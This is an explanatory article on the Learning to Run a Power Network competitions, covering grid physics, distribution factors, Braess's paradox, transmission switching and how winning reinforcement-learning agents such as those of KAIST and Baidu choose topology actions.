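# What Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn by Running a Power Grid: Switching Actions and Weak Points in the L2RPN Challenges

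## What is the Learning to Run a Power Network challenge?

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which computer programs operate a simulated electricity transmission grid. Réseau de Transport d'Électricité (RTE), which runs the French high-voltage grid, started the series in 2019. Entrants submit a program, and the organisers test it on periods of supply and demand that are new to it. They score it on whether it avoids a blackout and how much that costs. Many of the strongest entries use reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error.

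A program that does well in the challenge has found a few helpful switching actions among tens of thousands of possible ones. It is less obvious whether the program has also found the grid's weak points, or whether it would be useful to someone who wanted to cause a blackout.

### Lines, limits and cascades

A transmission grid carries electricity over long distances from power stations and wind or solar farms to local distribution networks. Its lines meet at substations, and the competitions treat all the customers behind a substation as a single "load". *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, the white paper for the 2020 challenge (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), gives a range of about 100,000 to 760,000 volts for transmission. High voltages reduce the power lost as heat, because the loss in a line grows with the square of the current and a higher voltage moves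 the same power with less current.

Heat also limits how much current a line can carry. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags far enough, the current can jump to the ground. Kelly and colleagues give this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Each line therefore has a thermal limit, and its *loading* is the current on it divided by that limit. A loading above 1 is an overload. Protection equipment disconnects, or "trips", a line that stays overloaded, because losing the line for a while is better than wrecking it.

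When a line disconnects, the power it was carrying shifts to other lines. Electricity can't be sent down a chosen route, because it spreads over all the available paths according to their resistance. If two identical parallel lines are each at a loading of 0.6 and one fails, the other rises to about 1.2 and trips too. The surrounding lines must then carry the power from both. Engineers call such a chain of failures a cascading failure, and it can black out a whole region.

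Operators guard against this with the *N-1 rule*, which requires the grid to stay within its limits both in its present state and after the loss of any single element. The two lines at 0.6 break the rule because losing one would overload the other. At 0.5 each, they would just satisfy it. Operators therefore deliberately leave much of a healthy grid's capacity unused. A line is *critical* if losing it in the grid's present state would overload other lines or cut off load. Which lines are critical depends on demand, weather and switching.

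When the grid is at risk of exceeding its limits, operators have several remedies, which Kelly and colleagues rank from cheapest to most expensive. They can switch a line in or out, or split a substation, which means assigning its lines, generators and loads to two separate busbars (the metal bars that join everything in a substation) so that it acts as two nodes. They can also *redispatch*, paying some generators to produce more than planned and others less. As a last resort, they can disconnect customers. Line switching and substation splits are both *topology actions*, meaning they change how the grid is connected, and they cost almost nothing.

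RTE is interested in cheap remedies because operators have to get more out of the grid they already own. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* that wind and solar power make flows less certain, while flat consumption leaves less money for new lines, which the public is reluctant to accept anyway.

Changing the topology is an attractive way to do that, but it is very hard to optimise. On the small 14-substation grid of the first competition, the 20 lines alone allow 2<sup>20</sup> on-off combinations, about a million. There are 2<sup>56</sup> ways, roughly 72 quadrillion, to assign line ends, generators and loads to busbars. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for solving every case is known. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der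 Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), reports that most earlier research dealt only with switching lines, not with splitting substations.

### Reinforcement learning applied to a grid

Reinforcement learning treats grid operation as a loop. At each step, a program called an *agent* receives a description of the grid, called the *state*, and picks an *action*, such as splitting a substation or doing nothing. The simulator then computes the next state and returns it with a number called the *reward*, which might be high when every line has room to spare and low after a blackout. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. In most L2RPN entries that use learning, a neural network computes all or part of the policy, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward.

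Many training methods also estimate a *value function*, the total future reward to expect from a given state. For a policy π it is

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,\right]$$

where *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps when the agent starts in state *s* and follows π until the episode ends, the 𝔼 stands for an average over what might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that lie further off. A second version, usually written Q(*s*, *a*), gives the expected total after taking one particular action in that state and following the policy from then on. An agent with a good Q could run a grid simply by taking the action with the highest value.

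With five-minute steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward one hour away keeps 89 per cent of its weight, but a reward one day away keeps less than 6 per cent. An agent trained this way has little reason to prepare for the next day's evening peak. Even with a discount factor closer to 1, the learning algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a blackout, a difficulty known as credit assignment.

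Agents can't learn by trial and error on a real grid, so RTE built a simulated one, Grid2Op. This open-source platform wraps a power-flow simulator, which solves the physical equations for the flow on every line, in the standard reinforcement learning interface. Entrants choose their own reward for training, and the organisers use their score only for the final ranking. Two agents with similar scores may therefore have trained on quite different rewards.

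### A week in Grid2Op

The 2020 NeurIPS edition, hosted by the machine-learning conference of that name, set the pattern for a typical episode. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective on that edition, describes a simulated week of 2,016 five-minute steps. Demand and generation follow a predetermined sequence that the agent cannot see in advance. Some lines go out of service for scheduled maintenance, and others disconnect without warning.

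At every step the agent receives the complete state of the grid, including the flow on each line, the power produced and consumed at each substation, and how long any line has been out. It can choose from more than 70,000 discrete topology actions and adjust 40 continuous settings for generator output. It can also do nothing, which is often right. In the 2019 competition, an agent that never acted had overloads on the vulnerable lines only 3 per cent of the time and did much better than one acting at random.

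The rules limit how much of the grid an agent can change at once. Grid2Op's *Parameters*, a page of the platform's documentation, gives a default limit of one substation and the status of one line per step. The organisers can also set a *cooldown*, the number of steps an agent must wait before changing the same line or substation again. In 2019 it was three steps. An agent that splits a substation at the wrong moment may therefore have to wait before it can reverse the split.

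Before taking an action, the agent can test it with *forward simulation*, in which Grid2Op uses a power-flow model to predict the resulting loadings. The ten best teams on each track in the NeurIPS edition all used forward simulation during the test. The prediction leaves out unannounced line losses, so an action can look safe and still leave the grid one failure away from collapse. Simulation also takes time. Entries had 30 minutes of computing time for an evaluation covering 24 separate weeks. An agent that survived them all would have had about 37 milliseconds per step, far too little to simulate 70,000 actions.

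By default, Grid2Op lets a line stay above its limit for two steps, or ten simulated minutes, and then disconnects it. If the line's loading passes a second, higher threshold, Grid2Op disconnects it immediately. A tripped line stays out for at least ten steps by default, and its flow moves to other lines, which may then overload too. Each edition of the challenge can change these numbers. In the 2026 benchmark described in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026), a line can stay overloaded for up to three steps and trips immediately above twice its limit.

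The episode ends early if any load loses its supply. Van der Sar and colleagues add the isolation of a generator as another ending condition, and in the 2026 benchmark a run also ends when the power-flow equations have no solution or the agent's redispatch cannot be carried out. This standard is much harsher than a control room's, where operators may disconnect some customers as a last resort. Because the game counts the loss of a single substation as a blackout, a line whose loss ends the game may be one that would bring down the region or only the last connection to a single town.

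Unlike real operators, agents under the basic rules do not have to keep the grid able to survive a loss that has not happened. Van der Sar and colleagues therefore describe these rules as an N-0 setting. An agent can break the N-1 rule at every step and still finish the week, as long as no loss occurs that the grid cannot withstand. To make agents less able to rely on luck, the organisers later added an *opponent*, a program that disconnects lines according to fixed rules.

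### How the scoring works

The 2020 NeurIPS edition scored each week on a scale from −100 to 100 with four fixed marks:

- −100 for a blackout at the very start
- 0 for the result of an agent that does nothing
- 80 for completing the week
- 100 for completing it with operating costs cut by a further 20 per cent

The final score was the average over the 24 weeks, two from each month. An entry that exceeded its computing time limit got −100.

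The costs behind the scale are easiest to see in the 2022 design, presented in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022). An agent is charged for the energy lost as heat in the lines, for any changes it makes to generation or storage, and, if it fails, for all the electricity it should still have delivered before the scenario ended. An early blackout therefore costs more than a late one, and any blackout costs far more than the other two items.

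Doing nothing is sometimes enough to complete a week, so the standard set by a score of zero varies from week to week. Krame Kadurha and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent completed 152 of 764 practice scenarios for the 2026 edition. In the 2020 NeurIPS edition, the organisers' expert system, which used hand-written rules instead of learning, scored about 25. The winner scored 59.26 on one track and 51.06 on the other, both well short of the 80 that an agent would have earned by completing every week.

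A few early blackouts can cancel out many good weeks, and the reference costs differ from one set of scenarios to the next, so a score of 59 does not mean that an agent survived 59 per cent of the time. An agent can even complete more scenarios and score lower. The 2026 entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 184 of 208 scenarios in the validation phase and scored 72.93, then completed 189 of 208 in the final and scored 64.39. They have not found the cause of the drop.

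Scores from different editions are not comparable. In 2019 the organisers rewarded spare capacity and ignored cost. A line with loading ρ below 1 contributed 1 − ρ² at each step, so lowering its loading from 0.9 to 0.8 earned 0.17, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 earned 0.03. A cascading failure reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero. The 2026 score gives 80 per cent of its weight to operating cost and 20 per cent to the share of available renewable energy that the agent uses.

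### The editions, 2019 to 2026

The table follows the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, the organisers' design papers and Grid2Op's list of competition environments. Most of the abbreviations in brackets refer to host conferences. "Curtailment" means cutting back wind or solar output, and "storage" means charging or discharging batteries.

| Edition | Grid | Permitted actions | What set it apart |
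|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (IJCNN) | 14 substations, 20 lines | Topology | Feasibility test with no outages |
| 2020 (WCCI) | 36 substations, 59 lines | Topology, redispatch | Planned maintenance |
| 2020 (NeurIPS), robustness track | 36 substations, 59 lines | Topology, redispatch | An opponent that cuts lines |
| 2020 (NeurIPS), adaptability track | 118 substations | Topology, redispatch | Test weeks with an unfamiliar share of renewables, between 10 and 30 per cent |
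| 2021 (ICAPS), "with trust" | 36 substations, 59 lines | Topology, redispatch | Alarms to a human operator |
| 2022 (WCCI) | 118 substations, 186 lines | Topology, redispatch, curtailment, storage | A generation mix for 2050, with under 3 per cent fossil power |
| 2023 (Delft) | As in 2022 | As in 2022 | Rerun of the 2022 challenge |
| 2023 (Paris region, "IDF") | 118 substations, 186 lines | As in 2022 | Alerts about line losses the agent may not survive |
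| 2026 (AI4RealNet) | 118 substations, 186 lines | As in 2022 | Three regions, each with its own opponent; a retraining step |

The table includes redispatch for the 2020 WCCI edition because Grid2Op's list marks it as available in that environment and the white paper had announced it beforehand. Van der Sar and colleagues, however, say that agents in that edition could use only topology actions.

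The grids are synthetic, adapted from standard test cases that power engineers have used for decades. Their time series for supply and demand are invented, and the organisers have shaped the grids to make a good contest. The 14-substation case came with no thermal limits. Two corridors connect its halves, and Marot and colleagues put the tight limits on only one of them, because overloading both at once would have left no path for rerouting. They then checked that a handful of fixed, expertly chosen topologies could together resolve 85 per cent of the overloads. An agent that learned to watch that corridor had therefore learned about a real weak point in the simulated grid, but one that the designers had put there. The same caution applies, to some degree, to every weak point that anyone finds in these environments.

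About 100 people signed up in 2019 and more than 300 for the 2020 NeurIPS edition. The first winner was a team from Geirina, a research institute of China's State Grid. In 2020, a team from the Korean university KAIST won the WCCI round, and the Chinese internet company Baidu, which had no background in the power sector, later won both NeurIPS tracks. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, did not expect anyone to deploy fully autonomous agents soon, so for the 2021 edition they changed the agent's role to an assistant that calls for help when it has little confidence in its own actions. Each call used up some of the operator's limited attention.

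Sources disagree about which 2023 competition an agent called LJN won. Van der Sar and colleagues credit it with winning the rerun of the 2022 challenge, but Krame Kadurha and colleagues and *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) trace it to the winning entry in the Paris-region edition. The Paris-region edition is much more likely, because LJN comes from a company, La Javaness, and the poster for TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition* restricted the rerun to students and researchers in the Netherlands. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) also lists a different agent as the top performer at Delft.

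The 2026 edition is part of AI4REALNET, a research project on artificial intelligence for critical infrastructure with a budget of just under €4 million, mostly from the European Union. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, coordinates the project, which runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026). Its partners include RTE and TenneT, the Dutch transmission grid operator. *AI Competitions*, AI4REALNET's call for expressions of interest, lists three open competitions planned for 2026, one each for power grids, railways and air traffic, with dates to be announced.

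The power-grid contest was over by 17 November 2026, the date of the paper by Krame Kadurha and colleagues. The contest's environment descends from the Paris-region one and allows one substation action and one line action per region at each step, so an agent can act in all three regions at once. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' entry, which finished among the top five, chooses actions by optimisation and forward simulation and has no learned policy. They do not name the winner.

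## How can one switching action relieve or overload a whole grid?

Circuit laws determine the effect of every switching action, so a power-flow model can calculate it beforehand, and an L2RPN entry can work without a learned policy. Because of these laws, one action at one substation can also change the flow on nearly every line of a grid.

### How power divides between paths

The voltage at every substation on an alternating-current grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, but the substations are not perfectly in step. Power flows from a substation that is slightly ahead to one that is slightly behind. The amount depends on the size of the lead and on the line's *impedance*, the alternating-current counterpart of resistance. For high-voltage lines, a good approximation is

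$$f_\ell = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_\ell}$$

where *f*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the power flowing along line ℓ from substation *i* to substation *j*. The phase angles *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> and *θ*<sub>*j*</sub> measure how far ahead each substation is, and *x*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the line's reactance, which makes up most of its impedance.

Engineers call this the *DC approximation* because the equation has the same form as Ohm's law for direct current. It ignores losses, differences in voltage level, and reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without delivering energy. Kelly and colleagues told entrants that the approximation loses little accuracy for the purposes of the challenge. Grid2Op still solves the full AC equations, so an agent's survival depends on those results.

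Two lines between the same pair of substations have the same difference in phase angle across them, so they share power in inverse proportion to their reactances. If one line has twice the reactance of the other, it will carry 30 MW of a 90 MW flow and the other will carry 60 MW. The lines' thermal limits don't affect this split, so the line with the lower limit may well carry the larger share.

Topology actions change how power divides among the lines by changing what connects to what. Opening a line removes a path. Splitting a substation lets its two busbars take different phase angles, so power arriving on one busbar no longer has to spread over the lines attached to the other. Neither action requires a generator to change its output.

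### Distribution factors

The DC equations are linear, so as long as the topology stays the same, moving 20 MW of generation from one place to another changes line flows exactly twice as much as moving 10 MW, whatever else is happening on the grid. Engineers can therefore calculate two tables in advance and use them to predict flows with simple arithmetic. Krame Kadurha and colleagues use both tables in their 2026 entry.

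A *power-transfer distribution factor* (PTDF), written Φ<sub>ℓ,*i*</sub>, is the change in flow on line ℓ when one extra megawatt enters the grid at substation *i* and leaves at a fixed reference point. Sending one megawatt from *i* to *j* changes the flow on line ℓ by Φ<sub>ℓ,*i*</sub> − Φ<sub>ℓ,*j*</sub>. If this difference is 0.3, generating 50 MW more at *i* and 50 MW less at *j* adds 15 MW to line ℓ.

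A *line-outage distribution factor* (LODF), written *L*<sub>ℓ,*e*</sub>, is the share of line *e*'s flow that moves to line ℓ when *e* disconnects. The flow on ℓ afterwards is

$$f_\ell^{(e)} = f_\ell + L_{\ell,e}\, f_e$$

If ℓ carries 40 MW, *e* carries 60 MW and the factor is 0.5, losing *e* raises the flow on ℓ to 70 MW. The factor can also be negative, in which case losing *e* relieves ℓ when both flows are positive.

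LODFs follow from PTDFs by a neat trick. Leave line *e* in place, inject some power at one of its ends, *i*, and withdraw the same amount at the other, *j*. Adjust the amount until the flow on *e* exactly matches it. Line *e* then exchanges nothing with the rest of the grid, which behaves as though *e* were gone. Since a fraction Φ<sub>*e*,*i*</sub> − Φ<sub>*e*,*j*</sub> of the injected power travels along *e* itself, the amount needed is *f*<sub>*e*</sub> divided by one minus that fraction, and so

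$$L_{\ell,e} = \frac{\Phi_{\ell,i} - \Phi_{\ell,j}}{1 - (\Phi_{e,i} - \Phi_{e,j})}$$

With three identical parallel lines, each carries a third of the power entering at one end. The factor is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2, so each surviving line picks up half of the lost flow. If *e* is a *bridge*, the only link between two parts of the grid, it carries all of the injected power. The denominator is then zero and the factor is undefined, which is correct because losing *e* would cut the grid in two.

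With these factors, a program can check the loss of each of 186 lines in turn without solving the power flow 186 times. But the factors hold for only one topology, so any switching action makes them out of date. The program that Krame Kadurha and colleagues submitted used the factors of the initial topology for the whole run because of a quirk in how it read the competition platform. The error probably did limited harm, since the program used the factors only to propose actions, which it then checked with a full AC simulation.

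The LODF formula also helps to distinguish leverage from criticality. The *leverage* of an action is how much it changes line loadings across the grid. When the action is the loss of line *e*, the change in loading on each other line ℓ is *L*<sub>ℓ,*e*</sub>*f*<sub>*e*</sub> divided by ℓ's limit. Line *e* is *critical* if losing it would overload another line. This depends on the flow on *e* and the spare capacity on other lines, but not on *e*'s own limit, so a line can be critical even when its own loading is low.

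### Counting the choices

If a substation has *d* elements (line ends, generators, loads and batteries), and each can go on either of two busbars, there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> assignments. Half of them are duplicates, because exchanging the names of the busbars leaves the circuit unchanged. Others would end the game at once by leaving a generator, load or battery on a busbar that has no line. If *n* of the elements are not lines, van der Sar and colleagues show that the number left is

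$$2^{d-1} - 2^{n} + 1$$

A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 64 − 8 + 1 = 57 usable arrangements, including the one with everything joined. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for reinforcement learning on power grids, gives 55 for the same mix of elements, because its formula subtracts the final 1 instead of adding it.

Each extra element roughly doubles the number of a substation's possible arrangements, so the largest substations account for most of the total. Van der Sar and colleagues list at most 178 substation actions for the 14-substation grid, 66,810 for the 36-substation grid and 72,107 for the 118-substation grid of 2020. The last two totals are close even though one grid has over three times as many substations. A single substation with 17 elements could explain this, since it alone can have up to 65,536 arrangements.

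The 118-substation grid also has 178 lines that an agent can open without cutting the grid in two. Pairing every substation action with every line action gives almost 13 million combinations, and there are more than five billion possible sequences of two substation actions. An agent can't safely shorten the search by choosing the best first action and then the best second one, because the first action changes the effect of every later one. Most of the strongest agents therefore pick from a short list of actions prepared before the competition.

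### A hub with two lines

Suppose generator A produces 120 MW and generator B produces 60 MW. Each feeds the same hub substation through its own line. Two lines, X and Y, run from the hub to a town that consumes 180 MW. X and Y have equal impedance, but X can carry 130 MW and Y only 80 MW. The lines from the generators have plenty of capacity.

With everything at the hub joined together, X and Y carry 90 MW each. X is at a loading of 0.69 and Y is overloaded at 1.13, even though the two lines could carry 210 MW between them. Splitting the hub so that A connects only to X, and B only to Y, raises X's loading to 0.92 and lowers Y's to 0.75. This removes the overload without changing either generator's output.

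The opposite split, with A on Y and B on X, puts Y at 1.50, which is worse than doing nothing. The hub connects four lines, so it has eight possible arrangements, and only one of them clears the overload while supplying the whole town. The other seven are the joined hub, the opposite split, and five that cut off a generator, cut off the town or force all the power onto one line.

In a quieter hour, A produces 80 MW, B produces 40 MW and the town consumes 120 MW. With the hub joined, X has a loading of 0.46 and Y has a loading of 0.75. The LODF is 1 in both directions, so if either line fails, its whole flow moves to the other. If Y fails, X can carry all 120 MW at a loading of 0.92. If X fails, Y reaches 1.50 and trips, and the town loses power. X is therefore the critical line, even though its loading is lower. The opponent in the 2026 edition chooses targets by a rule that favours heavily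 loaded lines, and it would cut Y rather than X four times out of five.

| Hub and lines | X, busy hour | Y, busy hour | X, quiet hour | Y, quiet hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Split, A with X and B with Y | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Split, A with Y and B with X | 0.46 | 1.50 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Joined, Y out | 1.38 | – | 0.92 | – |
| Joined, X out | – | 2.25 | – | 1.50 |

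In the quiet hour, the split that helped before still lowers the highest loading, from 0.75 to 0.62. The scoring rule of the 2019 competition would give X and Y together 1.37 points per step with the hub split and 1.22 with it joined. But the split removes the redundancy. If X fails, A has no route to the town, which loses 80 of its 120 MW. If Y fails, the town loses the 40 MW from B, but it would lose nothing if the hub were joined. An agent that was rewarded for low loadings and had never experienced a line failure would learn to make this split.

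Some teams try to avoid such splits by discarding every arrangement that leaves a busbar with fewer than two lines. Van der Sar and colleagues report that this reduced one agent's choices on the 14-substation grid from 178 to 73. The filter would still allow the hub split, because each busbar there has two lines, even though one of those lines leads only to a generator.

Giving up redundancy is sometimes worthwhile. In the busy hour, no arrangement of the hub can keep the whole town supplied after the loss of X. With the hub joined, Y would jump to 2.25 and trip, and the town would lose all 180 MW. Splitting the hub would keep Y within its limit and reduce the loss to 120 MW. RTE makes a similar choice on its 63,000- and 90,000-volt lines, where it applies the N-1 rule and may accept a local blackout to avoid an overload, according to *Scalable Iterative Algorithm for Solving Optimal Transmission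 Switching with De-energization* (2025). In L2RPN either blackout ends the game, so an agent has no reason to prefer the smaller one.

All five rows of the table come from the same calculation. Sorting them by their highest loading in the busy hour puts the best remedy at one end and the most damaging line loss at the other. The row with Y out describes both an accidental loss of Y and an operator's decision to open it, because the resulting circuit is the same. Running this calculation for every possible action would therefore rank both remedies and failures.

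The program by Krame Kadurha and colleagues uses the LODF formula for both purposes. When the grid is under stress, it ranks line openings by the highest loading each would cause and proposes up to three of them. Before maintenance takes a line out, it uses the formula to find which other lines would exceed their limits, and adjusts generation. Neither use made a detectable difference to the results. The full program completed 706 of 764 practice scenarios, compared with 702 without the line openings and 700 without the preparation for maintenance. Ranking both kinds of event with the formula takes little computation, but this program had other ways to find good actions.

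### Braess's paradox

Opening X or Y at the hub can only push more power onto the other line. On a grid with more loops, though, opening a line can remove an overload. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's journey slower. This effect, known as *Braess's paradox*, has a counterpart on power grids.

Suppose 100 MW has to travel from S to T, and there are two routes, one through P and one through Q. Lines S–P and Q–T have a reactance of 1, and lines P–T and S–Q have a reactance of 3. Each route has a total reactance of 4, so each carries 50 MW. Now add a line from P to Q with a reactance of 2. It joins the two low-reactance lines into a shortcut, and 25 MW crosses it. The flow on S–P and Q–T rises to 62.5 MW, while the flow on the other two lines drops to 37.5 MW. If S–P and Q–T each have a limit of 60 MW, the new line has overloaded both of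 them, and opening it removes the overload. Opening it also raises the maximum the grid can deliver to T from 96 MW to 120 MW, provided that the other lines have the capacity.

The effect also occurs without the DC approximation. *Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions* (2013) includes a small AC grid in which putting one extra line into operation raises the load on two others by 8.5 per cent. An increase of that size would trip a line already close to its limit, so adding a line that seemed to reinforce the grid could start a cascade.

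Reconnecting a line after an outage also adds a line to the grid. Many L2RPN agents follow a simple rule of reconnecting lines as soon as possible. This is usually sensible, but a careful agent simulates the reconnection first.

### What switching can save

*Optimal transmission switching* deliberately uses this effect. A conventional *optimal power flow* calculation finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the line limits. *Optimal Transmission Switching* (Fisher, O'Neill and Ferris, 2007) adds a variable for each line that is 1 when the line is in service and 0 when it is open. Open lines carry no power, and the DC equation applies only to lines in service. The solver then chooses the generator outputs and which lines to open together. Switching can save money because an overloaded line often forces operators to run an expensive generator in the right place while a cheaper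 one elsewhere runs below capacity.

In a test on a standard grid with 118 substations and 186 lines, a relative of the one in the larger L2RPN editions, opening the single best line cut the cost of generation by 6.3 per cent. Four generators changed their output, and the flow changed on 168 lines, or 90 per cent of them, reversing direction on four. Part of the change in flows came from the generators, so the 90 per cent figure overstates the effect of the switch alone. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, nevertheless treat such widespread effects as the main advantage of changing topology, because they regard the effects of changing generation or demand as more local.

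Fisher and colleagues' solver opened the middle link of a five-line arrangement like the one between S and T. They connect this arrangement to Braess's paradox, but note that other lines worth opening did not fit the pattern.

Most of the benefit came from very few lines:

| Lines the solver could open | Saving in generation cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 12.4% |
| 3 | 19.9% |
| 5 | 21.8% |
| 7 | 22.3% |
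| No limit (it opened 38) | 24.9% |

The best set of seven lines to open left out two from the best set of six, so adding one line at a time to the set would not have found it. When demand was raised by 10 per cent, the grid could not meet it with every line in service, but could with at least one line open.

The 25 per cent saving comes from one congested test grid whose generator costs vary widely. Halving the three highest costs reduced the saving to 16.2 per cent. The calculation also left out losses, reactive power and, in its basic form, the N-1 rule. *Optimal Transmission Switching With Contingency Analysis* (Hedman, O'Neill and colleagues, 2009) added the N-1 rule on the same test grid and a second one, and switching still reduced costs. The University of Wisconsin–Madison project page *Optimal Transmission Line Switching* gives savings of 13 to 25 per cent across the 118-substation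 grid and models of the New England system.

More cautious set-ups have produced much smaller savings. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) also used the 118-substation grid, but allowed splits at only two substations at a time and chose from the four arrangements that had most often been best. The largest saving, when costs were compared with a full AC calculation, was 0.147 per cent. The choice of substations and the limit of four arrangements explain some of the gap, and congestion probably explains much of the rest. *Reinforcement Learning versus Optimization for Optimal Transmission Switching* (2026) reports that savings were concentrated in heavily congested cases and levelled off after about three open lines. Its learned policy achieved 88, 97 and 89 per cent of the best possible saving when it could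 open one, two and three lines respectively, and never raised the cost.

The best line to open also changes with demand. In a small example in *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (2026), moving demand between substations changes which lines should be open, even though total demand stays at 100 MW. An operator therefore can't find the helpful switches once and leave them in place, and a list of critical lines from one hour may be wrong the next.

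Operators of real grids already switch lines for these purposes, mostly by hand. *Scalable Iterative Algorithm* describes switching as routine at RTE, where staff spend considerable time designing switching patterns. German law gives measures such as switching priority over redispatch, but *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026) reports that operators still often choose these measures manually. The paper presents a program, developed with the country's four transmission operators, that chooses switching and redispatch together while keeping the grid within its limits after each of hundreds of possible failures. A single model covering every failure case for a national grid with several thousand nodes can exceed a workstation's memory, so the program handles each case as a separate subproblem.

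The researchers discussed seven of the program's solutions for real grids with the operators. All seven passed a first assessment and a later check with full AC calculations. This is better evidence that switching solutions found by computer can be usable in practice than any saving on a test grid. It doesn't show how often the program succeeds, because the researchers selected which solutions to present. Others also can't repeat the work, because the researchers cannot publish the grid data.

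## Which switching actions do the strongest agents learn, and how?

Most of the leading L2RPN agents since 2020 have followed the same procedure, though they train in different ways. Before the competition, the designers cut the tens of thousands of possible substation actions to an *action library*, usually of 200 to 1,000 actions. During operation, the agent does nothing until the loading on some line gets close to 1. A trained model then ranks the actions in the library, and forward simulation checks the best-ranked ones before the agent takes any of them.

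### Libraries, thresholds and fixed rules

According to Marot and colleagues, all the teams in the 2020 NeurIPS edition ended up with at most 1,000 actions. Designers usually build these action libraries by brute force. A program runs through many practice weeks, and each time a line nears its limit, it simulates every possible action and plays the one that leaves the lowest maximum line loading. The designers then keep the actions chosen most often. This takes a lot of computation, but it is done before the competition, when there is no time limit.

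On the 36-substation grid, cutting the set of actions is less drastic than it sounds. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, found that one well-connected substation accounts for more than 97.9 per cent of the grid's 66,918 topology actions, while all the others together have only about 1,400. Building a library of actions for this grid therefore mostly means choosing which of that substation's roughly 65,000 arrangements to keep.

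An agent's *activation threshold* is the loading at which it starts to act. Van der Sar and colleagues list thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0, with an average of 0.93. An agent with a low threshold has to spend much of its training learning to leave a healthy grid alone, while one with a high threshold learns slowly because it rarely acts. Some teams train with a lower threshold than they use in the competition.

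Besides reconnecting lines as soon as they can, many agents follow a second hand-written rule. Once the highest loading falls below a threshold, which teams set between 0.8 and 0.95, the agents return split substations to the *reference topology*, in which everything at a substation is on the same busbar.

### KAIST: choosing a destination

The KAIST team that won the WCCI round in 2020 trained its agent to choose a target topology instead of a single move. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the agent starts to act when a line's loading passes 0.9. A neural network then proposes which busbar each element should be on, and a fixed rule decides which substation to change first. The network is a *graph neural network*, which passes information between connected parts of the grid, so its representation of each part includes information about the neighbouring parts.

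The agent judges a target by estimating the value of the *afterstate*, the grid after the agent's move but before demand and generation change. This leaves less to learn, because different moves can lead to the same afterstate. A joined hub and a badly split hub need different actions to reach the helpful split, but both end in the same circuit, with the same value. This approach also makes the network's output much smaller. The 36-substation grid has 177 line ends, generators and loads, so 177 two-way choices can describe any target, whereas a network that scored each substation action separately would need more than 66,000 outputs.

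The KAIST team also noted that an activation threshold changes the learning problem. Decisions now come at irregular intervals, so training credits each action with everything the agent earns until the next decision, *k* steps later:

$$R = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1}$$

The longer an action keeps the grid quiet, the more reward it collects, from two steps' worth for ten minutes to most of a day's worth if the effect lasts until the next evening. This makes credit assignment easier, because the agent no longer has to work out which of several hundred "do nothing" steps mattered.

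The KAIST agent is an exception among the winners because van der Sar and colleagues' comparison of methods lists no forward simulation for it. The team did not repeat its success in the NeurIPS edition later that year, although Marot and colleagues say it did not take part very actively.

Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2024) also used target topologies in *HUGO*, but drew them from a fixed list. To build the list, they ran a rule-based agent through many practice weeks on the 118-substation grid of 2022, counted how long it stayed in each topology, and kept the 500 most frequent. When the highest loading is between 0.85 and 0.95, the HUGO agent simulates jumping to each target and looks for one that would bring the loading below 0.85. It then moves there one substation at a time. Above 0.95, it falls back on an ordinary trained policy.

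Adding the 500 targets raised the mean score from 37.13 to 41.26 over 20 repetitions of 52 test weeks. Acting earlier does not explain the gain, because making the ordinary policy start at 0.85 as well, without the targets, lowered its score to 33.07. The gain came from a search through a list, which involves no learning.

### Baidu: evolving a policy

Baidu's agent, which won both NeurIPS tracks, used a library of 1,000 actions. A neural network with a few million parameters gave each action a probability. For each of the most probable actions, the simulator computed the highest loading that would result on any line, and the agent took the action for which this was lowest.

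The simulator's part in the decision makes this agent awkward to train. Standard methods calculate how a small change in the network's parameters would change the reward, but here the simulator picks a winner by comparison, and a small change in the parameters usually makes no difference until it suddenly changes the winner. Baidu's team instead used an *evolution strategy*, which treats the whole agent as a black box. It makes many copies of the network, adds random noise to the parameters of each, runs them all, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. In its standard form, the update is

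$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where *θ* stands for the network's parameters, *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> is the random noise given to copy *i*, *σ* sets the size of the noise, *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is how well that copy did, and *α* is the step size. The method needs only a final result for each copy, so the team could use the simplest reward of all, which was how long the grid kept running.

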